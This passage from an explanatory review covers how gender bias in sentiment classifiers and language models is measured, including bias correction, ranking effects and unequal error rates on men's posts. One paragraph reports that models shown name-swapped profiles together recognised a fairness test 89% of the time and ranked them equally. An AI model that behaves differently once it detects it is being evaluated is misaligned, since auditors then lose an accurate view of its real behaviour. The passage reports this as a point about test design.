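Gadhia and Hoyle's study of OLMo 3 also suggests that word counts are a poor guide to a model's behaviour, although it concerns the training stages after pre-training. Each of these stages made the model choose women more often for its stories. The odds of choosing a woman rose to 2.31 times their pre-stage level after the first stage, 2.77 times that level after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If half the characters had been women at the start, the share would have risen to 70% after the first stage and 76% after the third.

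The training data for the first stage contain 2.1 million examples, with 7.7% more female words than male ones. A model that chose genders in that proportion would make about 52% of its characters women. Most of the 15 tested occupations appear in the data mainly with men, which should have pushed the model the other way. Gadhia and Hoyle conclude that neither count explains the shift. The examples that matter most here, such as requests for stories, could still have an imbalance that doesn't show up in an overall count.

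A separate classifier also measured the sentiment of every sentence in the stories. When the prompt stated the character's gender, the model's stories before the later stages were about equally positive for both genders, with a male-minus-female difference of −0.04 standard deviations. After the three stages, the difference estimated by regression was about −0.50, −0.40 and −0.44. Stories about both genders became less positive, but stories about men dropped further. When the model chose the gender, the difference moved in the opposite direction, from −0.18 to between +0.02 and +0.23.

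These figures describe the tone of what a model writes, so they don't show how it would score someone else's text. The classifier that scored the stories could also have a gender bias, but a constant bias would have equally been present when it scored the stories written before the later stages, so it couldn't explain the change.

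## Do large language models show the same difference when they rate text?

Large language models sometimes change their ratings when only the gender in a text changes, but studies from 2025 and 2026 have found no consistent direction across models. Most of these studies looked at emotions, hate speech or decisions about people. Nobody seems to have published a mean polarity difference for a leading 2026 model on real reviews.

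### How a prompt changes the measurement

A fine-tuned classifier returns a score such as 0.634, which can show even a tiny effect of gender. A prompted model usually returns a label or a whole number. On a scale from 1 to 5, the smallest possible change is one step, which equals 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A mean polarity difference of 0.004 would therefore mean that the male version was rated one step higher in a net 1.6 of every 100 pairs. A pair with the same rating for both versions would show no difference, even if the swap made the model slightly less sure of its answer.

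Repeated answers to the same prompt can also differ. Suppose a model's ratings of one text have a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two single ratings then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.07, so the average over 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.002 from this noise alone. Averaging four ratings of each version would halve that error. Users can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers.

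In one study, five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, received job applications, credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. The study mainly compared races, but some results are relevant to any paired test. When a model received the same profile under four names in one request, it ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. A sentiment test should therefore put the male and female versions in separate requests. A model that receives both together will probably give them the same score, which is weak evidence of how it would rate either one alone.

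Applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names when rated one at a time from 1 to 5, a difference of about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference was not significant after correction for 36 tests. Rewording the instructions had no measurable effect when Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications. It had seemed to reverse the difference in an earlier comparison, but only because the two groups of names had appeared on different applications.

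The effect of training data is harder to study in these models because most developers don't publish their pre-training data. Without it, researchers can't count the gendered words or retrain the model on an edited copy. If two such models differ, the cause could be their pre-training text, their later training or something else.

### Emotion ratings converted to polarity

The emotion ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected with the Equity Evaluation Corpus come closest to a sentiment test. They measure intensity, so converting them to polarity requires an assumption. In the table, the most intense joy counts as 1, no emotion as 0.5, and the most intense anger, fear or sadness as 0. Each value is the male score minus the female score.

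| Model | Joy | Anger | Fear | Sadness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.004 | +0.010 | +0.017 | +0.009 | +0.008 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.006 | +0.006 | +0.008 | +0.003 | +0.003 |
| Phi-3.5 | −0.001 | 0.000 | +0.003 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| TinyLlama | −0.002 | −0.017 | −0.004 | −0.001 | −0.006 |

On average, the first three models rated both positive and negative emotions as slightly stronger in women. Three of the four emotions are negative, so sentences about men come out as more positive overall. With mostly joyful sentences, the same models would have favoured women. The sign of a mean polarity difference can therefore depend on the mix of test sentences, even if a model always treats gender in the same way. Most of the sentiment systems in the 2018 competition favoured women on this corpus, but they predicted polarity directly, so the results are only roughly comparable.

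### Emotion labels for the same caption

In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models infer different emotions from the same scene when only the person's gender changes. They took 1,000 computer-generated captions of photographs, each describing a person, an activity and a place, and made a male, a female and a gender-neutral version of each. Six models, all given the same prompt, then picked the person's likely emotions from a list of 26.

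For each model and emotion, the researchers used a chi-square test to compare how often the label appeared for men and for women. This test checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. These are all the significant results.

| Model | Emotions with a significant gender difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Doubt/confusion |
| Mistral 7B | Pleasure |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Anticipation, sensitivity |
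| GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek, TinyLlama | None |

Herbert and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a significant bias on at least one emotion, but their table shows this for only three of the six. Even those results are weak evidence, because the researchers ran 155 tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. About eight tests should have been significant by chance, and only four were. None of the four would remain significant after a standard correction.

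However, the test could have missed real differences because it treats the male and female captions as unrelated samples, which loses the main advantage of counterfactual pairs. Counting how often a label appeared in only one version of a caption would have been more sensitive. The study also doesn't group the emotions into positive and negative, so it gives no mean polarity difference.

Herbert and colleagues define an unbiased model as one that assigns every emotion equally often to men and women. They chose this baseline because nobody knows the true distribution, and they accept that men and women may express emotions differently. Human ratings don't show whether they do. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) analyses recordings of actors performing emotions, in which human raters scored the women's emotions about 0.055 higher in intensity on a scale from 0 to 1.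 The women may have acted more intensely, or the raters may have been biased. The equal baseline is easier to defend for swapped captions, since both versions describe the same behaviour.

The researchers also tried to make Mistral 7B less sensitive to gender. When they told it to disregard any gender bias, the number of emotions with a significant difference stayed at one. Adding two example captions, identical except for gender and with the same labels, raised the number to five. Fine-tuning on 100 other captions in both male and female versions reduced it to zero, and the average chi-square value fell from 0.9 to 0.3. The same balancing method often reduced the mean polarity difference on film reviews.

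A small amount of fine-tuning data can change a model's answers considerably. Herbert and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Mistral on 200 captions about women and another on 200 about men, then tested both copies on the gender-neutral captions. The copy trained on women chose "suffering" 79 times and "fear" 23 times, while the copy trained on men chose them 20 and 59 times. But the two sets of training captions described different photographs, so the contrast may have little to do with gender.

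### A different standard for the same sentence

A rating can also change because the model applies different definitions to different groups. Wang and Song (2026) looked for this in hate-speech detection in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They used 421 template sentences, each in seven versions that name different groups, such as women, Muslims or immigrants. Four models from Chinese developers labelled each version as hateful or not and gave a short reason.

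All four models had high balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless texts), from 95% to 97%. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash, 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.6 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, though the 0.6-point gap could be chance.

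The stated reasons suggest why. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but classed the version about trans people as hate speech against a group. Wang and Song found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates in which Hy4 missed the version about women and got other versions right. The distinction may be partly reasonable, since "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. But it doesn't justify every case, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women as a group.

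Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't significantly reduce the gap for women in Hy4 (8.3 to 6.7 points) or DeepSeek (4.4 to 2.6 points). The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4's gap for them grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

Comparing labels or scores would have revealed the gaps but not the shift in definition. In sentiment rating, such a shift might not affect the scores. A model could treat a complaint as anger when it comes from a man and as distress when it comes from a woman, yet rate both versions 0.2, which would make the mean polarity difference zero. Asking the model for reasons could expose the difference, although the reasons it gives may not be what determined its answer.

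The study's seven groups don't include men, so it can't provide a male-minus-female difference. Wang and Song also had the four models label about 4,900 film reviews as positive or negative, but they didn't swap genders in the reviews. The models' balanced accuracies were 92% to 95%.

### Sentiment classifiers as measuring instruments

Researchers also use sentiment classifiers to look for bias in text that language models write. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) took the openings of Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and had older models such as GPT-2 continue them. It scored the results with VADER, the word-list tool, and counted scores of 0.5 or higher as positive and −0.5 or lower as negative. With Wikipedia's own text included, 17.0% of the texts about men and 17.8% of those about women were positive, a difference that could be due to chance. The negative shares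 were 6.9% for men and 4.7% for women, a significant difference in favour of women.

The openings were about different people, so some of this gap may reflect the actors' lives or roles. The choice of measure also mattered. Dhamala and colleagues also used a classifier for "regard", meaning how favourably a text presents a person rather than its overall tone. By that measure, texts about men were more often positive in Wikipedia and in every model's output.

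More recent audits have produced mixed results. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested 22 models and found that changing a pronoun in the prompt changed the sentiment of the answer in many cases, but not in a consistent direction.

Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice, with users who stated their gender, age and origin. Averaged over age and origin and converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the published VADER scores are higher for replies to male users than to female users, by about 0.004 for GPT-4 and 0.04 for Llama. The Llama difference is uncertain because there were only 30 questions with one answer each, and it is a little under two standard errors from zero if the comparisons are independent.

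In *From Individuals to Interactions* (Xu and Wang, 2025), six models wrote stories about a man and a woman, and a DistilBERT sentiment classifier labelled the sentences in which each character was the subject. The share of positive sentences was 4.2 percentage points lower for men than for women in Gemini 2.0 Flash's stories and 4.1 points lower in GPT-4o's. Phi-4's overall gap was practically zero because opposite effects cancelled out. The share was 5.4 points lower for men in its stories about couples, relatives and close friends, but higher for men in the three other kinds of relationship.

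### Removing the classifier's own bias

Any such audit can confuse the bias of the text with the bias of the classifier that scores it. If the classifier's preference simply adds to the score, then

measured gap = real difference in tone + classifier's preference for male wording

Suppose texts about men score 0.008 higher than texts about women, and the classifier favours male wording by 0.005. The real difference in tone is then 0.003. If the classifier favoured female wording by 0.005 instead, the real difference would be 0.013, because the bias would have reduced the measured difference.

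One check is to neutralise gendered words before scoring, for example by replacing "he", "she" and all names with the same neutral term. This removes most of the gender cues, so the gap in the example should shrink from 0.008 to about 0.003. Dhamala and colleagues replaced names with "Person" for this reason. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) used ChatGPT-4o as the judge and took a weaker precaution. The researchers labelled the two answers "text1" and "text2" without stating which was for a man, but gendered words in an answer could still reveal this.

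Xu and Wang neutralised the gendered words in the character profiles that accompanied their stories. The share of words about warmth was 5.2 percentage points higher for women than for men before the change and 4.9 points higher afterwards, so gendered words explain little of the gap.

For the sentiment of the stories, they swapped the genders instead and scored each character again. A swap reverses the classifier's preference but does not change the tone, so the gap in the example would become 0.003 − 0.005 = −0.002. Averaging the two gaps, (0.008 − 0.002) / 2, gives the real difference of 0.003. In the stories, the average gap was −1.83 percentage points before the swap and −1.58 after it. Averaging these gives a difference in tone of about −1.71 points, which leaves only 0.12 points for the classifier's preference for female wording.

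The gap changed direction in about 17% of individual cases, so the classifier is less reliable for single stories than for the average. Its bias may also vary with the kind of text, and a value measured on short template sentences may not apply to stories. A researcher who wants to subtract the bias should therefore measure it on gender-swapped versions of the texts under study.

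## What can the difference show about harm, and what does it miss?

A well-measured non-zero difference shows that the gendered words in the test texts changed the classifier's scores. It doesn't show why they did, whether anyone is worse off, or how the classifier scores other texts. A shift of 0.005 rarely changes a film's ranking much, but it can change the order of films with nearly equal scores. The measure also can't detect whether error rates differ by the author's gender. In several studies, sentiment classifiers made more errors on texts by men.

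### Why the words moved the score

Yeganegi, Hassani and Komendantova (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Bias in Social Media Sentiment Analysis*, scored sentences such as "My daughter is in an earthquake" with five common sentiment tools. One of them, SentimentR, adds up values from a word list, with 0 as neutral and anything below −0.05 as negative. Four of the nine gendered word pairs tried in this sentence got different scores.

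| Pair | Male version | Female version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| son / daughter | −0.20 | +0.04 | −0.24 |
| brother / sister | −0.04 | −0.20 | +0.16 |
| uncle / aunt | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| brother-in-law / sister-in-law | −0.04 | −0.18 | +0.14 |

The word list probably gives positive values to "daughter" and "brother" but not to "son" and "sister", which would explain these results without any general preference for men or women. The mean polarity difference over all nine pairs is only about −0.004. But if an aid agency used the tool to find negative posts after an earthquake, it could miss a post about a daughter and find an otherwise identical post about a son.

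### Should both versions get the same score?

Garg and colleagues defend the swap test partly on the grounds that comparing error rates can't separate reasonable uses of gender from unreasonable ones, because error rates contain no information about which influences on a prediction are acceptable. The swap test also avoids an old objection to counterfactuals about people, because it only requires changing a word in a sentence. The objection is that it may make little sense to imagine someone with a different race or gender and an otherwise identical life.

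The main objection is that equal treatment is sometimes wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues give the example of the US draft, which applies to men but not to women, in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025). "My son got his draft notice" could be a plain report, while the same sentence about a daughter is probably a mistake or a joke. They tested ten language models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods for reducing bias can backfire when a difference between groups matters.

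*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may recognise such differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. The models did better on four benchmarks when asked to identify relevant differences before deciding. A sentiment classifier that ignored gender would have a mean polarity difference of zero, but it would miss what is odd about the daughter's draft notice.

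This objection mostly does not apply to template sentences if the rest of the sentence determines the sentiment. Garg and colleagues included some template sentences in their tests for this reason.

In film reviews, swapping the gendered words can change a review's meaning and therefore its correct score. Suppose this happens in 5% of reviews and lowers the correct score of the female version by 0.05 in each. This alone would produce a mean polarity difference of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, more than the median size of 0.0016 that Jentzsch and Turan measured with unaltered training reviews.

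Some of the word pairs make the problem worse. The longest list pairs "feminism" with the rare word "masculism" and includes "god", which occurs more than 5,000 times in the data, presumably often in exclamations. A difference of a few thousandths on full reviews is therefore weak evidence of unfairness, even when it is highly statistically significant.

### From a score to a film's ranking

Jentzsch and Turan didn't test whether their classifiers would change film recommendations, but a simple example shows how large the effect could be.

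Suppose a site ranks 1,000 films by the average polarity score of their reviews. The film averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the classifier lowers the score of every review of a film about women by 0.005. Applying the full 0.005 to every such review is pessimistic, because a mean polarity difference of 0.005 comes from comparing all-male with all-female versions of reviews, while many real reviews mention both men and women.

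If a film in the middle of the ranking lost 0.005, it would fall about 20 places. Near the top, where the scores are further apart, the film in tenth place would fall about one place. If we pick one film about men and one about women at random, the bias reverses their order about 1.4% of the time.

Chance has a larger effect than the bias on any one film's average score. With 100 reviews whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of 0.03, six times the shift. But unlike chance, which raises some averages and lowers others, the bias always lowers the scores of films about women.

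A ranking can also turn a small difference into a large one. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine six job applicants. Employers find the three men relevant with probabilities of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A site that sorts by relevance puts all the men first. Singh and Joachims assume that the attention an applicant gets falls with position j as

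attention = 1 / log(1 + j)

They write that the women get 30% less exposure, but this formula gives 45% less. The 30% matches the gap between the two groups' shares of all attention, about 64% and 36%.

A shift of 0.005 could have the same effect. If six films were exactly tied, it would put the three about women last, and they would lose the same 45%. If the films were 0.05 apart, the order would not change. The loss also depends on how the site ranks films. Singh and Joachims suggest that sites could vary the order so that each item gets attention in proportion to its relevance. A film scored 0.770 instead of 0.775 would then lose less than 1% of its attention.

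A shift of 0.005 would make little difference on a site that counts positive reviews instead of averaging scores. It would change about one label in 200 if scores are evenly spread, and fewer if few scores lie near the cut-off.

Another classifier might give both versions the same score in 179 of 180 pairs, but score the male version 0.95 and the female version 0.05 in the last pair. Its mean polarity difference and mean absolute difference would both be 0.9 / 180 = 0.005. For a film with thousands of reviews, the two classifiers would have about the same effect on the film's average score.

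For a small film with five reviews about women, the rare error is much more serious. About one such film in 36 would have a misread review, which would lower its average by 0.18, enough to move a film from the middle of the ranking into the bottom 4%. Rare errors matter even more when a system acts on single texts, as a helpline queue does. Researchers could reveal these errors by publishing the largest differences alongside the average.

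### A zero difference with unequal errors

All of these consequences affect the people a text mentions. A classifier can also harm the people who write the texts, even if it ignores gendered words completely.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men each write a negative post. The classifier correctly labels 90% of openly negative posts but only 40% of understated ones, whoever wrote them.

| | Women's posts | Men's posts |
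|---|---|---|
| Openly negative | 800 | 600 |
| Understated | 200 | 400 |
| Recognised as negative | 720 + 80 = 800 | 540 + 160 = 700 |
| Missed | 200 | 300 |

Changing "dad" to "mom" in any of these posts leaves the score the same, so the mean polarity difference is zero. But the classifier misses 30% of the men's posts and 20% of the women's.

Smirnov and colleagues found a gap in this direction in real posts. They tested 18 classifiers, including word lists, fine-tuned models and large language models, on 1.7 million self-tagged posts from TalkLife, a social network for sharing emotional experiences. Each classifier was tested on 16 moods, five broader emotions and two sentiments, for a total of 414 combinations.

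The researchers had chosen their tests in advance for the nine classifiers that weren't large language models. This table counts the cases where a classifier mistook negative for positive, or the reverse, significantly more often in posts by men.

| Level of analysis | Comparisons | More errors on men's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 18 | 18 |
| Five emotions | 45 | 43 |
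| 16 moods | 144 | 115 |

Error rates were never significantly higher for women. The tests treat posts as independent, although the average user wrote about 12, so they somewhat overstate significance. That is unlikely to explain such a one-sided result.

All nine large language models also made more errors on men's posts, but this part of the study was exploratory. To protect users' privacy, the researchers ran only models they could download, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 30B. The results therefore don't show how large the gap is in the leading models of 2026.

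### How much the gap could distort a study

To estimate the practical effect, Smirnov and colleagues compare two groups that express an emotion equally often, one made up of women and the other of men. If the classifier misses a share e of the women's posts and e + Δ of the men's, the emotion will seem more common among the women by

(1 − e) / (1 − (e + Δ)) − 1

In the invented example, this is 0.8 / 0.7 − 1, or about 14%. In the real data, it exceeded 10% in 48% of classifier-mood pairs and was at most about 50%. Averaged over classifiers, it was highest for "excited" (24%), "furious" (17%) and "lonely" (16%), and lowest for "annoyed" (4%).

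These figures are upper limits for most studies, because few compare only women with only men. If the share of women in the example rose from 50% to 60%, the share of recognised posts would rise from 75% to 76%, and the emotion would seem 1.3% more common. Smirnov and colleagues cite a 20% rise in anxiety after a Spanish prime minister's election as a typical finding in this field. A change in the share of women posting could hardly explain a rise that large, since even a switch from only men to only women would make "anxious" seem about 12% more common on average.

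### Why classifiers make more errors on men's texts

Two earlier studies of TripAdvisor reviews help narrow down the cause. Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, trained classifiers to predict the ratings that British reviewers gave hotels and restaurants. After training on 4,000 reviews of three-star hotels, half by men and half by women, the predictions correlated with the real ratings at about 0.78 for women's reviews and 0.76 for men's.

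A shortage of men's texts in the training data can't explain this gap. Even classifiers trained only on men's reviews did better on women's. Their correlation was at least 0.775 for women and at most 0.76 for men. The same pattern appeared in almost every other comparison. Matching the gender of the training reviews helped less than doubling their number.

Mistakes by outside labellers can't explain it either, because the reviewers chose the ratings themselves. But people have the same difficulty. Smirnov and colleagues analysed 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, along with readers' guesses at the emotion in each. The readers were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's.

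The most likely explanation is that men's texts contain fewer explicit signs of feeling. Thelwall (2018) reached this conclusion in *Gender bias in sentiment analysis* using a word-list tool, and adapting the list to each gender didn't solve the problem. The small gaps for "annoyed", "frustrated" and "angry" would be consistent with men expressing anger more openly, but the large gap for "furious" would not.

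This also affects whether the gap counts as unfair. If a lonely man writes a post that barely hints at his loneliness, a neutral label may describe the text correctly. That may be good enough for a company that wants to know the tone of its reviews, but a support service looking for people in distress would overlook him, whatever the reason for the label.

Thelwall suggests measuring accuracy separately for each gender and multiplying men's results by a correction factor. In the invented example, the factor would be 800 / 700, or about 1.14. This corrects the totals if the gender of each post's author is known, but it doesn't identify the 300 missed posts.

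Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues say their classifiers' lower scores for sentences about men are consistent with Thelwall's work. But Thelwall measured accuracy on texts written by men, and that accuracy could be low even if a classifier scored every sentence about men too high.

### People whom a male–female comparison leaves out

The mean polarity difference compares only two genders, as does most research on gender bias. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) cites a review of about 200 articles on gender bias in language technology, almost all of which treated gender as binary. Studies that compare authors by gender have the same limitation. TalkLife users can describe themselves as non-binary, but Smirnov and colleagues had too few posts from these users to analyse.

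Sentiment classifiers may have problems with text about non-binary people. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) reports that singular "they" and newer pronouns remain rare in training data, and that models handle them less accurately than "he" and "she". *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) reports that words for non-binary people, such as "genderqueer", had different associations with pleasant and unpleasant words than "male" and "female" did. The words closest to these non-binary terms in the models' word representations were derogatory. These tests measure associations between words, so they don't show how large the effect on a sentiment score would be.

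Yeganegi and colleagues add a gender-neutral version to each male–female pair of sentences. SentimentR gave "My wife is in an earthquake" and "My husband is in an earthquake" the same score of −0.20, but gave the version with "spouse" +0.04. A test that compared only the male and female versions would miss this difference. But "spouse" is more formal than "wife" or "husband", and "pibling", the neutral word for an aunt or uncle, is so rare that it may be missing from a classifier's vocabulary. Neutral family words are also a poor substitute for texts about people who are known to be non-binary.

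Gender can also interact with race. In this invented example, the numbers are average polarity scores for sentences with different first names.

| | Men's names | Women's names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Black | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Suppose a classifier's mean score is 0.52 for white women and Black men, and 0.50 for white men and Black women. Men and women both average 0.51, and so do Black and white people. Separate tests for gender and race would find no difference, although the classifier favours women among white names and men among Black names. *Mapping the Multilingual Margins* describes a regression that includes a term for the interaction between gender and race. In this example, the term is the gap between women and men among Black names minus the same gap among white names, or (0.50 − 0.52) − (0.52 − 0.50) = −0.04.

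The researchers applied the method to emotion scores from five kinds of model in English, Spanish and Arabic, and many of the systems had significant biases of this combined kind. However, the models were often inaccurate, and their scores had correlations of between 0.11 and 0.64 with human ratings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad could have run a similar test on the names in their corpus, but they analysed gender and race separately.

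### Why a test that finds nothing can't certify a classifier

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that their tests can find bias but can't rule it out. A classifier could pass them and still harm people, because the test sentences don't cover every kind of bias or text.

A bias result means little without the classifier's accuracy on similar texts, because a classifier can also show no gender difference by failing to detect sentiment. Two of the five tools that Yeganegi and colleagues tested, VADER and TextBlob, rated every earthquake sentence as neutral. They therefore showed no gender bias on these sentences, but they also failed to classify news of a relative in an earthquake as negative.

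A classifier that gets a perfect result on a good test can still make rare errors. If none of 1,584 independent pairs changed label, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, or 2,000 changed labels in a million texts. The uncertainty is larger with template pairs, because they aren't independent. Any such limit applies only to sentences like those in the test.

A film site could learn more by testing the whole system on its own reviews. It could swap the genders in them, score them again, rebuild the ranking and count how many films move on or off the front page. The site would need a separate test to find out whether the classifier is less accurate for some reviewers than for others, comparing its scores with the reviewers' star ratings.
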